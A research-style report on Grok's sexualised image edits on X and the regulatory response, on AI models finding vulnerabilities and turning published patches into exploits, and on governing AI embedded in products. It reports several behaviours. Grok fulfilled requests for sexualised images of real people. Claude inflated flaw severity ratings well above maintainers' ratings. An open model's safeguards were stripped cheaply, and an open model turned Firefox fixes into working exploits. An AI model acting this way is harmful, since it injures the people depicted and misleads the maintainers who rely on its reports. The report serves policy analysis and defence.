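### Grok inside X

In December 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI let users of X edit photographs by replying with a request to Grok, its chatbot. Fontana and colleagues explain that an abuser previously had to find a tool, supply a picture, make the fake in private and then post it somewhere else. On X the picture was often there already, and Grok's reply was a public post.

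Because the images were public, outsiders could count them, and several did:

| Who counted | Period | Finding | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics | 25 December to 1 January | 53 percent of images showed people in "minimal attire", 81 percent of them women | Images from 50,000 tweets mentioning Grok |
| The New York Times | Nine days from late December | At least 1.8 million sexualised images of women, out of 4.4 million images | Review of posts, scaled up |
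| Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) | 29 December to 9 January | About 3 million sexualised images, out of 4.6 million | Sample of 20,000, sorted with AI and scaled up |

Computer Weekly reported the first count, and The New York Times' *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (2026) reported the second. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reported that 12,995 of the images in CCDH's sample, or 65 percent, were sexualised.

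The totals for all images are close to direct measurements, while those for sexualised images are estimates. None of these totals is a count of victims, since one woman may appear in hundreds of images and some adults asked Grok to edit pictures of themselves. Many of the images showed underwear or swimwear rather than nudity.

CCDH's estimate of 23,000 sexualised images of children implies about 100 such images in the sample, so sampling error alone is roughly 20 percent either way. Even the low end would be about 18,000 images in 11 days. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, describes the figure as "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. But 23,000 is a central estimate, not a minimum, and "sexualised images" is a broader category than the legal one of child sexual abuse images.

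On 9 January, X limited Grok's image tools on its platform to paying users. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok that weekend. On 14 January, X announced that Grok would no longer edit real people into revealing clothing. The separate Grok app still made such edits, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*.

The restrictions didn't end the abuse on X either. Fontana and colleagues collected about 2 million public Grok conversations between 19 February and 27 March, and examined 50,041 in which Grok had made an image. An AI model flagged 2,643 in which Grok had fulfilled a request for sexualised images of real people. A human reviewer confirmed 1,526 of these, or 3.05 percent of the conversations examined. The share is 2.94 percent without the 57 in which the user claimed to be the person shown.

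The 65 percent and 3 percent figures are not directly comparable, because CCDH counted any sexualised image, while Fontana and colleagues counted only those where a user had explicitly asked for a sexualised image of a real person. The method also matters, since their figure would have been 5.3 percent instead of 3.05 if they had relied on the AI model alone. The gap is large enough that the share probably did fall, but nobody has applied one definition to both periods.

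The confirmed cases came from 839 users. The 170 who appeared more than once accounted for 56 percent of the cases, and nine users accounted for 20 percent. Since this is a sample, some users who appeared once had probably made other requests that the researchers missed, so the true concentration is likely higher. Suspending a few persistent users could prevent much of the abuse. But hundreds of others made at least one such image, as one would expect when making one takes only a single typed sentence.

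### What regulators did next

Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) began on 12 January. Ofcom can fine X up to £18 million or 10 percent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In serious cases it can ask a court to order payment firms and advertisers to withdraw from the site, or internet providers to block it. In October Ofcom narrowed the case to X's duties over illegal content. After nine months, it had made no finding.

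Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* explains that Ofcom could investigate X for spreading the images but not the standalone Grok service for making them, because Britain's Online Safety Act did not cover that kind of generation. CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes* reports that Britain's data protection regulator opened its own investigation.

The European Commission opened a case under the Digital Services Act, which requires the largest platforms to assess the risks their services create. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports had assessed Grok, and that one had rated the spread of child abuse images a "low risk item". Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed new rules when it hadn't enforced the ones it had.

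The European Commission's November 2025 proposal to amend the AI Act did not cover nudification. The EU's member governments and the European Parliament both added a ban in March 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on 'nudification' apps* (2026) explains that the ban covers AI systems sold to make intimate images without consent or child abuse material, and systems sold without reasonable safeguards against making such material. The second part applies to general-purpose products like Grok. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 percent of annual turnover, and national authorities handle most enforcement, according to Kitson's *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (2026).

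The ban took effect on 2 December 2026. Mantzarlis (2026) reported in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* that nine of the ten biggest nudification sites were still online that day. The tenth, which came under Estonian law, appeared to have closed. Together the ten had received more than 6 million visits from the EU in October. Austria's Green party complained that Austria had not yet named an authority to enforce the ban (Grüne, 2026).

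It is too early to judge the law on its first day, but we can already see where enforcement will be hard. The Commission sent formal questions to Apple, Google and Meta, which have offices and lawyers in Europe. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) observe in *Targeted and Ignored* that most of the harm is on small sites, often offshore, while the EU's strongest duties fall on the largest platforms. They want app stores, payment firms, hosts and companies that register web addresses to share responsibility.

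### Did less effort mean more victims?

The figures for each stage rise impressively until one looks at their units.

| Stage | What people no longer needed | Best figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared code, 2017 | Film-industry skills | About 90,000 | Forum subscribers, including onlookers |
| FakeApp, 2018 | Programming | Over 100,000 | Downloads, by the maker's own claim |
| DeepNude, 2019 | Many pictures of the victim | None reliable | – |
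| Telegram bot, 2019–20 | A good computer | 104,852 | Women in publicly posted images |
| Websites, October 2026 | Telegram | 38 million | Visits to ten sites in a month |
| Phone apps, to January 2026 | A visit to a disreputable site | 705 million | Downloads, mostly for other purposes |
| Grok on X, 2025–26 | A separate place to post | About 3 million | Sexualised images in 11 days, consent unknown |

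Only the Telegram figure counts victims, so the table can't show that the number of victims rose at every step. Two of the steps still give fairly good evidence about the effect of easier access, because ease changed much more than the underlying technology. The Telegram bot used a version of DeepNude's software, and within about a year it had produced fakes of more than 100,000 women. The bot ran for far longer than DeepNude was on sale, which explains part of the difference. On X, users made millions of sexualised images within days of getting an editing tool in their replies, though websites had offered cruder and often more explicit fakes for years.

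Once a single photograph was enough to make a fake nude, classmates and coworkers became targets alongside actresses. Umbach and colleagues surveyed more than 16,000 adults in ten countries, and 2.2 percent reported that somebody had made or shared a sexual deepfake of them or threatened to. In a 2024 survey of young Americans by the child-safety group Thorn, about 6 percent of teenagers said they had been victims. The surveys covered different populations and used different questions, so the higher figure for teenagers doesn't prove an increase over time.

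Publicity is a serious rival explanation to easier access. South Korean police recorded 297 deepfake sex crimes in the first seven months of 2024, about 42 a month. In late August a scandal broke over Telegram rooms full of fake images of students and teachers. The total for the year reached 1,202, or about 181 a month from August to December. Easier tools can't explain such a sudden fourfold rise. More victims found out and came forward, police looked harder, and some people may have learned from the news that the tools existed. The Grok episode was also a craze, which Musk joined by posting a picture of himself in a bikini, so novelty probably accounts for some of its volume.

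Better image quality explains some of the growth after 2022, since a convincing fake is more attractive to make and does more damage. But it explains little about the Telegram bot, which used borrowed software, or the sudden jump on X.

Some of the apparent rise in fake nude images comes from researchers being able to see more of them. Nobody could count what DeepNude's buyers made on their own computers, whereas Grok published its output under its own name. Searches can also overcount. Shultz and colleagues searched 200 websites for all 720 members of the European Parliament and reported that one in six of the women were "depicted in or associated with" deepfake pornography. They found manipulated images still online of eight members, all women. Most of the other women counted had a page in their name that linked to a nudification tool, or an old search result for content that may never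 have existed.

Making the images easier to create very probably led to more of them and to a wider range of victims. It has not been proven that the number of victims rose with *each* step, and the fairly flat traffic to websites since 2023 is some evidence against it.

### Did regulators lose control?

The number of people a government could restrain varied from case to case instead of falling steadily. The author of the 2017 code was anonymous, DeepNude had one maker who gave in overnight, and the websites had dozens of operators in many countries. With Grok, a single company controlled the model, the platform and the audience.

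This supports the other explanation, that the last stage stood out because it gave regulators their first large company to act against. The EU agreed on its ban nearly seven years after DeepNude appeared but within months of the Grok scandal. About two weeks after the surge began, before any regulator had made a finding against it, X also made a change to its product that no court order against a copy of DeepNude could have achieved.

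But having a large company to act against is of limited use if that company responds only after the damage. People had already made about 3 million sexualised images by the time X introduced its main restriction, and regulators had received no warning from its earlier risk reports. The two readings are compatible, because the integration made abuse effortless and also made the responsible company easy to find. Action against X does nothing about the older sites, which are still running.

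### Data that would decide

X holds the most useful evidence. Its logs could show, hour by hour, how many people asked for sexualised edits, how many succeeded and how many different people they targeted. If easier access is the main cause, the number of new victims should have jumped when editing became available and dropped sharply on 9 and 14 January, even though news coverage was at its height. If publicity is the main cause, the number should rise and fall more closely with news coverage. X also said in January that it would block some edits only in countries where they were illegal, so researchers could compare those countries with others on the same days.

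To measure displacement, researchers would need to know whether people X refused then went to the dedicated websites. Daily traffic to those sites around 14 January would give a first indication. The EU's ban offers another test over the coming year. If enforcement works, visits from the EU to the ten biggest sites and their replacements should fall relative to visits from elsewhere, although some Europeans will hide their location.

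Neither source would reveal images that people make and share privately. The best evidence for those would be a victim survey that asked the same questions every year, including when the person first learned of the image and, if they know, what kind of tool made it. The definition would also have to stay fixed, because researchers disagree about what to include. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026) counts threats made for money as well as making and sharing the images. Umbach and colleagues' survey, which predates both the Grok episode and the Take It Down Act, could serve as the baseline if someone repeated it in the same ten countries.

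## Can defenders use the delay? The case of software vulnerabilities

The people shown in fake nude images had no warning that the tools were coming. In software security, one company gave defenders early access to a dangerous capability and has kept a public record of the repairs. That record helps test the case for preparation, which depends on defences arriving before a capability spreads.

### From a flaw to a repaired computer

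A *vulnerability* is a flaw that somebody could use to attack a program, and an *exploit* is code that does so. Removing the danger takes five steps:

1. Somebody finds the flaw.
2. Somebody confirms that it is real and reports it privately to the program's *maintainers*, who are often volunteers if the program is open-source.
3. The maintainers write a fix, or *patch*.
4. They ship the patch in an update.
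5. Users install the update.

Whoever finds a flaw customarily keeps the details secret for 90 days or, if the maintainers release a patch sooner, until about 45 days after the patch. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* quotes a security expert who thinks this custom rests on outdated assumptions. One is that probably nobody else has spotted the flaw, which is less likely when anybody can run a similar model on the same code.

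AI has sped up finding and confirming flaws the most. A model can read far more code than a person can, and if it also builds a working demonstration of a flaw, the maintainers know that the flaw is real. Writing the fix is harder to automate. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked two frontier models to repair six serious flaws. The models seldom produced a complete fix that left the rest of the program working as before. AI does better when engineers use it on code they know. Anthropic reported in May 2026 that business customers had patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks with one of its public models, mostly because they were fixing their own software.

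Shipping and installing updates have changed least. IT staff often have to test an update before installing it, in case it crashes their systems, and many updates require taking a machine out of service (Axios, *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours*, 2026).

### The head start of April 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not release its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public, because the model was too good at hacking. Instead, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, would use the model to find and fix flaws in their own software. More than 40 other organisations that maintain important software also got access, and Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use. Anthropic reported that the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including one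 that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

Project Glasswing restricted access while helping defenders prepare, much as Toner recommends with the idea of an adaptation buffer. In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including some in health care, power and water, and said it expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). In August, less than three months later, Z.ai released GLM-5.3, the open-weight model that came close to Mythos Preview's hacking skills. Defenders who had counted on six months got less than half of that, though one such model doesn't refute a forecast about many companies. Some defenders also lost access to the newer Mythos 5 for part of June under the Commerce Department's order.

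### How large the advance was

Anthropic had a commercial interest in describing its model as uniquely powerful, and some security experts didn't believe the description. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier called the launch a "fantastic PR move". In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws and objected that Anthropic was withholding the details outsiders would need to check.

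Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a June review of the public evidence, partly supports Schneier's view. It separates finding flaws from exploiting them, and estimates that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 at exploiting them, with a likely range of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released in the same month as Mythos Preview, was about three months ahead.

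The review's conclusions about finding flaws are much less certain. Across 21 major organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities recorded in May was 262 percent above the 2025 level. But Project Glasswing also sharply increased spending, and older models might have found many of the same flaws if somebody had paid to run them as widely. The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, had already used other AI scanners. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI thinks the model's practical advantage in finding flaws lies more in raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws matter.

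If that is right, Anthropic's restriction withheld less than it seemed to. Attackers could already use public models to look for flaws, but they lacked a cheap way to turn a flaw into an attack. Defenders with money could also have started searching before April.

### What the public record shows

Anthropic publishes a running count of the flaws its models have found in open-source software. The May figures come from Openwall (2026), a security project that quoted them at the time, and the November figures come from Anthropic's dashboard.

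| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 |
| Reported, with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Maintainers had fixed more than six times as many flaws by November as by May, yet the number waiting for a fix had tripled.

Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck produced a harsher count using Anthropic's *ledger*, a public list of flaws reported or due to be reported. According to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026), he found 217 flaws marked fixed and 4,866 more reported to maintainers. Anthropic had yet to report another 193.

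KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) explains why 217 and 629 differ. The higher figure includes every patch maintainers have released, whether or not they answered Anthropic's report, while the lower one depends on how the ledger labels each entry. The higher figure is probably closer to the truth, because the labels seem to be updated late. Between September and November, the ledger gained only 15 fixes, while the dashboard's count of patches rose from 421 to 629. Even so, about seven in eight of the reported flaws had no known patch.

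Neither figure includes the flaws that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco fixed in their own products, which may be where Project Glasswing helped most. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in a single version of its Firefox browser after testing Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Anthropic model. In April, Firefox's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, wrote that "Defenders finally have a chance to win, decisively" (quoted by Willison).

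Leicht and Phillips-Robins thought that a few weeks' head start might be enough for the owners of important software. That looks about right for Mozilla, which has its own security engineers, but volunteer projects are much slower. Some asked Anthropic to send fewer reports because they needed more time to write patches, and a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average. There are also too few people to check possible flaws before they are reported. By October, Anthropic's models had flagged over 29,000, of which people had reviewed about 6,000, according to its *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). NIST, the American standards agency that keeps public records of vulnerabilities, is struggling too. Resilient Cyber reports that it gave up scheduling work on about 29,000 entries in its backlog.

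It is hard to judge how dangerous the unpatched flaws are. Outside security firms confirmed 94 percent of the 6,376 findings they reviewed for Anthropic, though that figure includes duplicates and flaws that nobody plans to fix. Anthropic has also sent thousands of unchecked reports to maintainers who asked for them, leaving volunteers to check them. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead maintainer, went through 34 reports and found that 19 weren't vulnerabilities and six were minor. Other projects probably get more useful reports, since curl is so thoroughly checked. But Claude seems to exaggerate how serious flaws are. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compared ratings for the same flaws and found that Claude rated 91.5 percent of them high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3 percent.

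Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws by 22 May, and the customary 90 days from then ended on 20 August. The next day, analysts were discussing GLM-5.3, an open-weight model with similar skills. So when it appeared, maintainers had had the full 90 days for at most a third of the flaws that Anthropic would report by November.

### When the fix gives away the flaw

Attackers can compare the code before and after a patch to work out what flaw it fixed. Skilled attackers have always been able to use the *patch gap*, the time between a fix becoming public and users receiving it. The gap mattered less when an expert needed several weeks to work out an exploit. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2020 analysis in which 16 of 25 exploits took a month or more to appear, and reports tests at Anthropic in which Mythos Preview needed hours to develop an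 exploit.

That model was restricted, but in October Epoch AI repeated the exercise with GLM-5.3, which anyone can download. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 turned fixes Mozilla had published but not yet shipped into working attacks on six Firefox releases, at about $1,000 each. The attacks let an attacker read files on the computer of anyone who visited a malicious web page. The six releases were all the versions current between 17 September and 26 October, according to KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026). Epoch AI informed Mozilla, which fixed the vulnerability in Firefox 159 on 27 October.

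The restriction on Mythos Preview couldn't stop attackers from exploiting flaws that published fixes reveal. Open-weight models are only 6 to 7 months behind in hacking, and an attacker who starts from a fix doesn't need a model that is good at finding flaws, because defenders have already found them. Each fix that comes out of Project Glasswing therefore protects the people who install it but, for a time, helps attackers against everyone else.

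Defenders who publish a fix before users can receive it have a few options, all with drawbacks. The obvious one is to release the fix sooner. In Anthropic's sample of Firefox fixes, the median wait from publication to release was 19 days. Mozilla has since moved its small updates from monthly to roughly weekly, but that is still too slow against an attacker who needs two days. The six releases Epoch AI examined came out over 40 days, about one a week, and the model succeeded against every one. It needed between 12 and 48 hours each time, according to the Russian report *GLM 5.3 превращает исправления в уязвимости* (2026).

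Mozilla could instead keep a fix secret until the update is ready. That would remove the gap between the fix becoming public and the update's release, but fewer people could check the fix, and a faulty update could break the browser for about 200 million users. Mozilla already describes its security fixes as ordinary improvements to avoid attracting attention, but GLM-5.3 still recognised them.

Attackers can't yet do this to every program. The same researchers spent about $100,000 trying to attack Google Chrome in a similar way and failed, though a better model might succeed. Even with a working exploit, a criminal still has to bring victims to the page and avoid detection.

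### Twice the flaws at the same rate

The catastrophe that some people expected after April does not appear to have happened. More than 100,000 vulnerabilities had been recorded in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. Yet the share that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4 percent. Software makers are also fixing far more flaws. Microsoft fixed over 1,400 in October, more than in any earlier full year, as Krebs on Security reported in *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026).

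The steady share is less comforting than it sounds. In round numbers:

- 1.4 percent of 50,000 flaws is 700 exploited flaws
- 1.4 percent of 100,000 flaws is 1,400 exploited flaws

If attackers could still exploit only 700 flaws a year, the share of flaws exploited would have fallen to 0.7 percent when the total doubled. The share stayed constant, so exploitation has grown as fast as discovery. The 2026 figure may still rise, because attackers have had only a few weeks to exploit the flaws recorded in the autumn.

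Doubling the number of exploited flaws does not necessarily double the harm. A flaw may let criminals into one company or thousands, and users who install updates sooner will suffer less. Investigators may also have become better at noticing attacks.

So far, attackers have exploited a smaller share than usual of the flaws that Anthropic found. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) traced 442 published vulnerabilities to the company and found that attackers had exploited two. The usual rate of 1.4 percent would mean about six. Garrity concludes that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. But maintainers heard about these flaws privately and could often publish a patch along with the details, so a successful head start would also produce a low number. VulnCheck sells data on vulnerabilities, which gives it a reason to play down a competitor's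 findings.

Attackers already exploit some flaws within hours of disclosure. Digital Today describes two flaws in tools for programmers, one exploited within 20 hours and the other within 10. Even a company that installs every update the next day could have been too late for the second.

### Hospitals, schools and old devices

Most organisations take much longer than a day. Companies that use Microsoft's automatic patching service for Windows are among the quicker. An update typically takes seven days to reach 90 percent of their devices, and the service forces a restart only on day 11, according to Xiao and colleagues. At the slow end, exploited flaws typically take three months to patch, Infosecurity Magazine reported in October, citing the credit-rating firm Moody's.

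Suppose a fix becomes public on day 0. The number of days on which an attacker has a working exploit and the organisation still lacks the fix is then:

| | Installed on day 11 | Installed on day 90 |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit ready on day 30 | 0 | 60 |
| Exploit ready on day 1 | 10 | 89 |

Faster exploits take away the safety that well-run organisations used to have, and make a bad situation worse for the rest.

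Hospitals are likely to be slow to install patches. A scanner may run software that only its manufacturer can change, and the hospital may be able to switch the scanner off only at set times. A school may have nobody whose job is to install updates. Xiao and colleagues expect medical devices, industrial machinery and internet-connected household gadgets to become even more exposed as exploits get cheaper. Some old devices no longer get patches, so no head start will fix them. Their owners can only replace them or keep them off the internet.

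Giving hospitals and schools access to a model like Mythos Preview would do little for most of them, since they don't write the software they use. They benefit more when the software's makers have access and can push out updates automatically. Chrome's silent updates are among the best protection a small school has, though some users resent them when the download is a language model. For equipment that can't be updated this way, Anthropic recommends measures that don't depend on a patch, such as stricter default settings, a second login check and good records of who has used a system. These take staff time, which small organisations are short of.

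### Measuring whether the buffer is long enough

The number of flaws found is a poor measure of safety. A better measure would record four dates for each serious flaw: when the fix became public, when it shipped, when 90 percent of affected machines had it, and when the first attack occurred. Defenders have enough time if the fix usually reaches 90 percent of affected machines before the first attack. The figures should be reported separately for hospitals, schools and other sectors that are slow to install fixes, because an average dominated by automatically updated browsers would hide their delays.

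The queue of unpatched flaws should also shrink. The dashboard gained 208 patches in the two months or so before November. At that pace, maintainers would need more than three years to clear the 4,458 flaws then waiting, even if Anthropic reported no more.

Anthropic could test directly whether the queue is dangerous by running each strong new open-weight model on the programs in its ledger and counting how many of the unpatched flaws the model finds without help. If it found very few, maintainers could safely take longer, but if it found hundreds, the head start was too short for those projects. Epoch AI could also repeat its Firefox test on each new model and publish how often the update reaches users before the model produces a working attack.

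Finally, investigators would need to count victims as well as exploited flaws, and record whether a patch existed at the time of each attack. If criminals entered a hospital through a flaw whose patch had been available for three months, funding should go to installing updates. If maintainers had not yet fixed the flaw, funding should go to the volunteers who write patches.

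## Who is answerable for AI built into other products

Hospitals and schools depend on software makers to repair the programs they use, and more and more of those programs contain AI. Built-in AI may be harder to govern than a chatbot, because people can't object to AI they don't know they have. It may also be easier in one way, since one vendor can change it on every device. How hard it is to govern depends largely on who can still change the running copy.

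### Models that come with other software

Gemini Nano, the language model in Chrome, is the best-documented case. The privacy consultant Alexander Hanff writes on his blog, That Privacy Guy, that he created a new Chrome profile on a Mac in April 2026 for an automated audit. No human typed or clicked anything in the profile, but the Mac's own log of file changes shows that Chrome created a folder for the model and moved 4 GB of weights into it within 14 and a half minutes, alongside a routine security update.

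Google does not publish how many computers have the file. Hanff's illustrative range of 100 million to 1 billion assumes that 3 to 30 percent of Chrome's users received it. Engadget's *Chrome downloads a 4GB AI file without user consent, researcher alleges* reports that its writer found no copy on a second Mac or on a colleague's laptop.

Google doesn't expect users to keep track of the AI model that Chrome downloads. When Ellis (2025) asked on a developers' forum how to tell which version of the model Chrome had downloaded, Thomas Steiner of Google replied that users won't know when an update has happened, though developers can look up the version on a special page. Steiner later told Mummery (2026), in *What's the best way to prematurely terminate a model download*, that users can't stop the download once it has started.

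Even users who know about the 4 GB AI model on their disk may misjudge what it does. They might assume that the "AI Mode" button in Chrome 147's address bar uses it. According to Hanff, the button sends every query to Google's servers, while the local model handles less visible jobs such as help with writing in text boxes.

Microsoft publishes more about its models, including a date and version number for each update to the AI in Copilot+ PCs (*ai components release information*). But owners can't remove most of these components because, as Notebookcheck explains, they are part of Windows itself. The update files that administrators download by hand have grown from under 800 MB to between 4 and 5 GB because they include the models, according to Windows Latest's *Windows 11 AI Component updates* (2026).

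Microsoft added its Copilot assistant to consumer subscriptions for Word, Excel and its other office programs, and raised the price. In October 2025 Australia's competition regulator sued, alleging that Microsoft had misled about 2.7 million customers by telling them their only choices were to pay more or cancel. Microsoft also had a cheaper plan without Copilot, but customers saw it only after they began to cancel. Microsoft apologised and offered refunds.

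Some AI also acts while its owner is away. OpenClaw, a free program that became popular in January 2026, runs in the background on a user's computer, takes instructions through messaging apps and checks every half hour for anything to do. By the end of that month, Censys counted more than 21,000 installations visible from the open internet, up from about 1,000 a week earlier. People install OpenClaw knowingly, but responsibility for it is divided. The owner decides what the agent may access, volunteers write the program, and the model it uses often belongs to a company such as Anthropic or OpenAI.

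### Chinese models in American products

Companies also build products on models they have downloaded, and then no vendor can change the model from outside. On 20 November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint report by their Republican chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) and Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) summarise its three main examples:

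- Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on American servers. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day.
- DoorDash has approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families, counting only those that cost at least $5,000 to run.
- Anysphere built Composer 2, the main model in its Cursor coding tool, on a base model from Moonshot. The public learned this only after an independent developer identified the base.

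The chairmen offer these cases as examples and, in the parts Bot Mutiny reviewed, don't accuse the companies of breaking any law. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, explained the company's use of Qwen by calling the model "fast and cheap", according to an April letter from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026).

Airbnb and DoorDash had paid no Chinese developer, so their accounts would show no purchase. The chairmen also say that Chinese models made up 41 percent of downloads from the leading model library over a year. Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* had already used that figure, but cautioned that downloads alone don't translate into products. It also reported that people had made more than 200,000 models from Qwen, so tracing them all would be hard.

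Even a federal website has used one of Alibaba's models, to help people search proposed regulations, Reuters reported in *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (AsiaOne, 2026).

### Months or years

The chairmen compare Chinese AI with network equipment from Huawei and ZTE. A House committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but small and rural carriers kept buying it because it was affordable and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The chairmen write that removing technology embedded so deeply "takes years and costs American taxpayers billions of dollars", and they predict the same for AI models, according to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026).

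The chairmen's evidence about AI suggests that replacing a model takes less time than replacing Huawei's equipment, which is unfinished after six years. They write that replacing altered models can take "months of work". DoorDash estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system would take up to six months, and said it could switch away from most of its other uses almost immediately. Congress ordered the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's models within 30 days (Sharma, 2026, *Open-Weight Diplomacy*).

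The chairmen have a stronger case when they say that Chinese models are hard to find. A company can download a model once, alter it, rename it and pass it on inside another product without mentioning where it came from. This makes a model harder to trace than a radio on a mast, which stays where it was installed.

Sharma, who wrote before the chairmen published, thinks the Huawei comparison fails for the model file, which its owner can keep forever, but holds for updates, expertise and tools. A company that wants next year's model has to go back to the supplier, and leaving will be harder if its engineers and tools are used to one Chinese family of models. Sharma considers the dependence shallow for now, because a user who can retrain on an American model next quarter is not locked in.

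The chairmen's 12 recommendations address both worries. To reduce dependence, they want an American open-weight initiative. The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models* reports that it would include access to federal computing and a push for agencies to use the results. To make models traceable, they want a standard for recording each model's origin, and an *AI bill of materials* that lists the models inside a product. They would also bar Chinese models from high-risk functions in critical infrastructure and, with narrow waivers, from federal systems and contract work. The bar on federal use is the easiest of these to enforce because the government can write it into its own contracts.

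None of the three companies immediately answered Smalley's request for comment. Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies welcomed the findings and said that companies will always accept security risks for a lower initial cost. In the same week, the Trump administration was considering a rule that would make companies publish their use of Chinese models. Airbnb and the Chinese embassy had responded earlier to related measures. Airbnb said its AI runs "overwhelmingly on US-origin models", which could be true even with 80,000 daily exchanges on Qwen if its other uses are much larger. The embassy objected to politicising trade and technology.

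The chairmen also rely on a September advisory in which American agencies accused six Chinese developers of copying American models through distillation. China's foreign ministry rejected the advisory as a smear, according to *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* (Stan, 2026). In August, experts quoted by the Chinese state outlet Global Times in *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash on use of Chinese AI* (2026) called the inquiry political and predicted higher costs for American consumers. They are probably right about the costs, since price is the main reason companies chose these models.

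### Provider, builder and user in European law

The EU's AI Act divides responsibility by role:

- A *model provider* develops a general-purpose model and puts it on the European market, as Alibaba does with Qwen.
- A *system provider* builds a model into something people can use, such as a support assistant, and offers it under its own name.
- A *deployer* uses such a system in its work. Somebody using AI privately has no duties.

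One company may have several roles. Google is both the model provider and the system provider for Gemini Nano in Chrome. If Airbnb offered its Qwen assistant in Europe, it would be both the system provider and the deployer.

Model providers must document their models for regulators and for companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most capable models, which the law identifies mainly by training computation, must also assess and reduce severe risks, keep those models secure and report serious incidents. System providers and deployers have their heaviest duties in *high-risk* uses such as hiring, credit scoring and medical devices.

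After the amendments of 2026, these are the main dates:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of model providers; models already on the market have until 2 August 2027 |
| 2 August 2026 | The European Commission can enforce those duties; chatbots must tell people they are dealing with AI |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring software |
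| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in products that have their own safety laws, such as medical devices |

A company that modifies someone else's model can become a model provider itself. Under the Commission's non-binding guidelines of July 2025, this happens when the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original, and the company is then responsible only for its changes. Anysphere's Composer 2, which is built on a Moonshot model, would be well over that threshold. Lee Robinson of Cursor said in March 2026 that the Moonshot base accounted for about a quarter of the computation behind the finished model, so Anysphere's own training used about three times as much as the base, or nine times the threshold.

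Computation is a poor guide to how dangerous a change is, though. According to the House report, as Bot Mutiny relates, testers removed most of the safeguards from the newest model by Zhipu (the company also known as Z.ai) for about $4,400. Its refusal rate fell from roughly 95 percent to between 3 and 6 percent. Suppose a rented chip costs $2 an hour and does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second:

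- $4,400 pays for 2,200 hours
- 2,200 × 3,600 × 4 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 3 × 10²¹ operations
- one third of the training estimate for Kimi K2.5, another large open-weight model, is about 1.9 × 10²⁴ operations

The change would have to require about 600 times as much computation before the person who made it took on a model provider's duties. A separate rule for high-risk systems applies regardless of computation. A company becomes the provider of such a system if it puts its name on one, substantially modifies one, or turns a general tool into one, for instance by adapting a downloaded model to screen job applicants.

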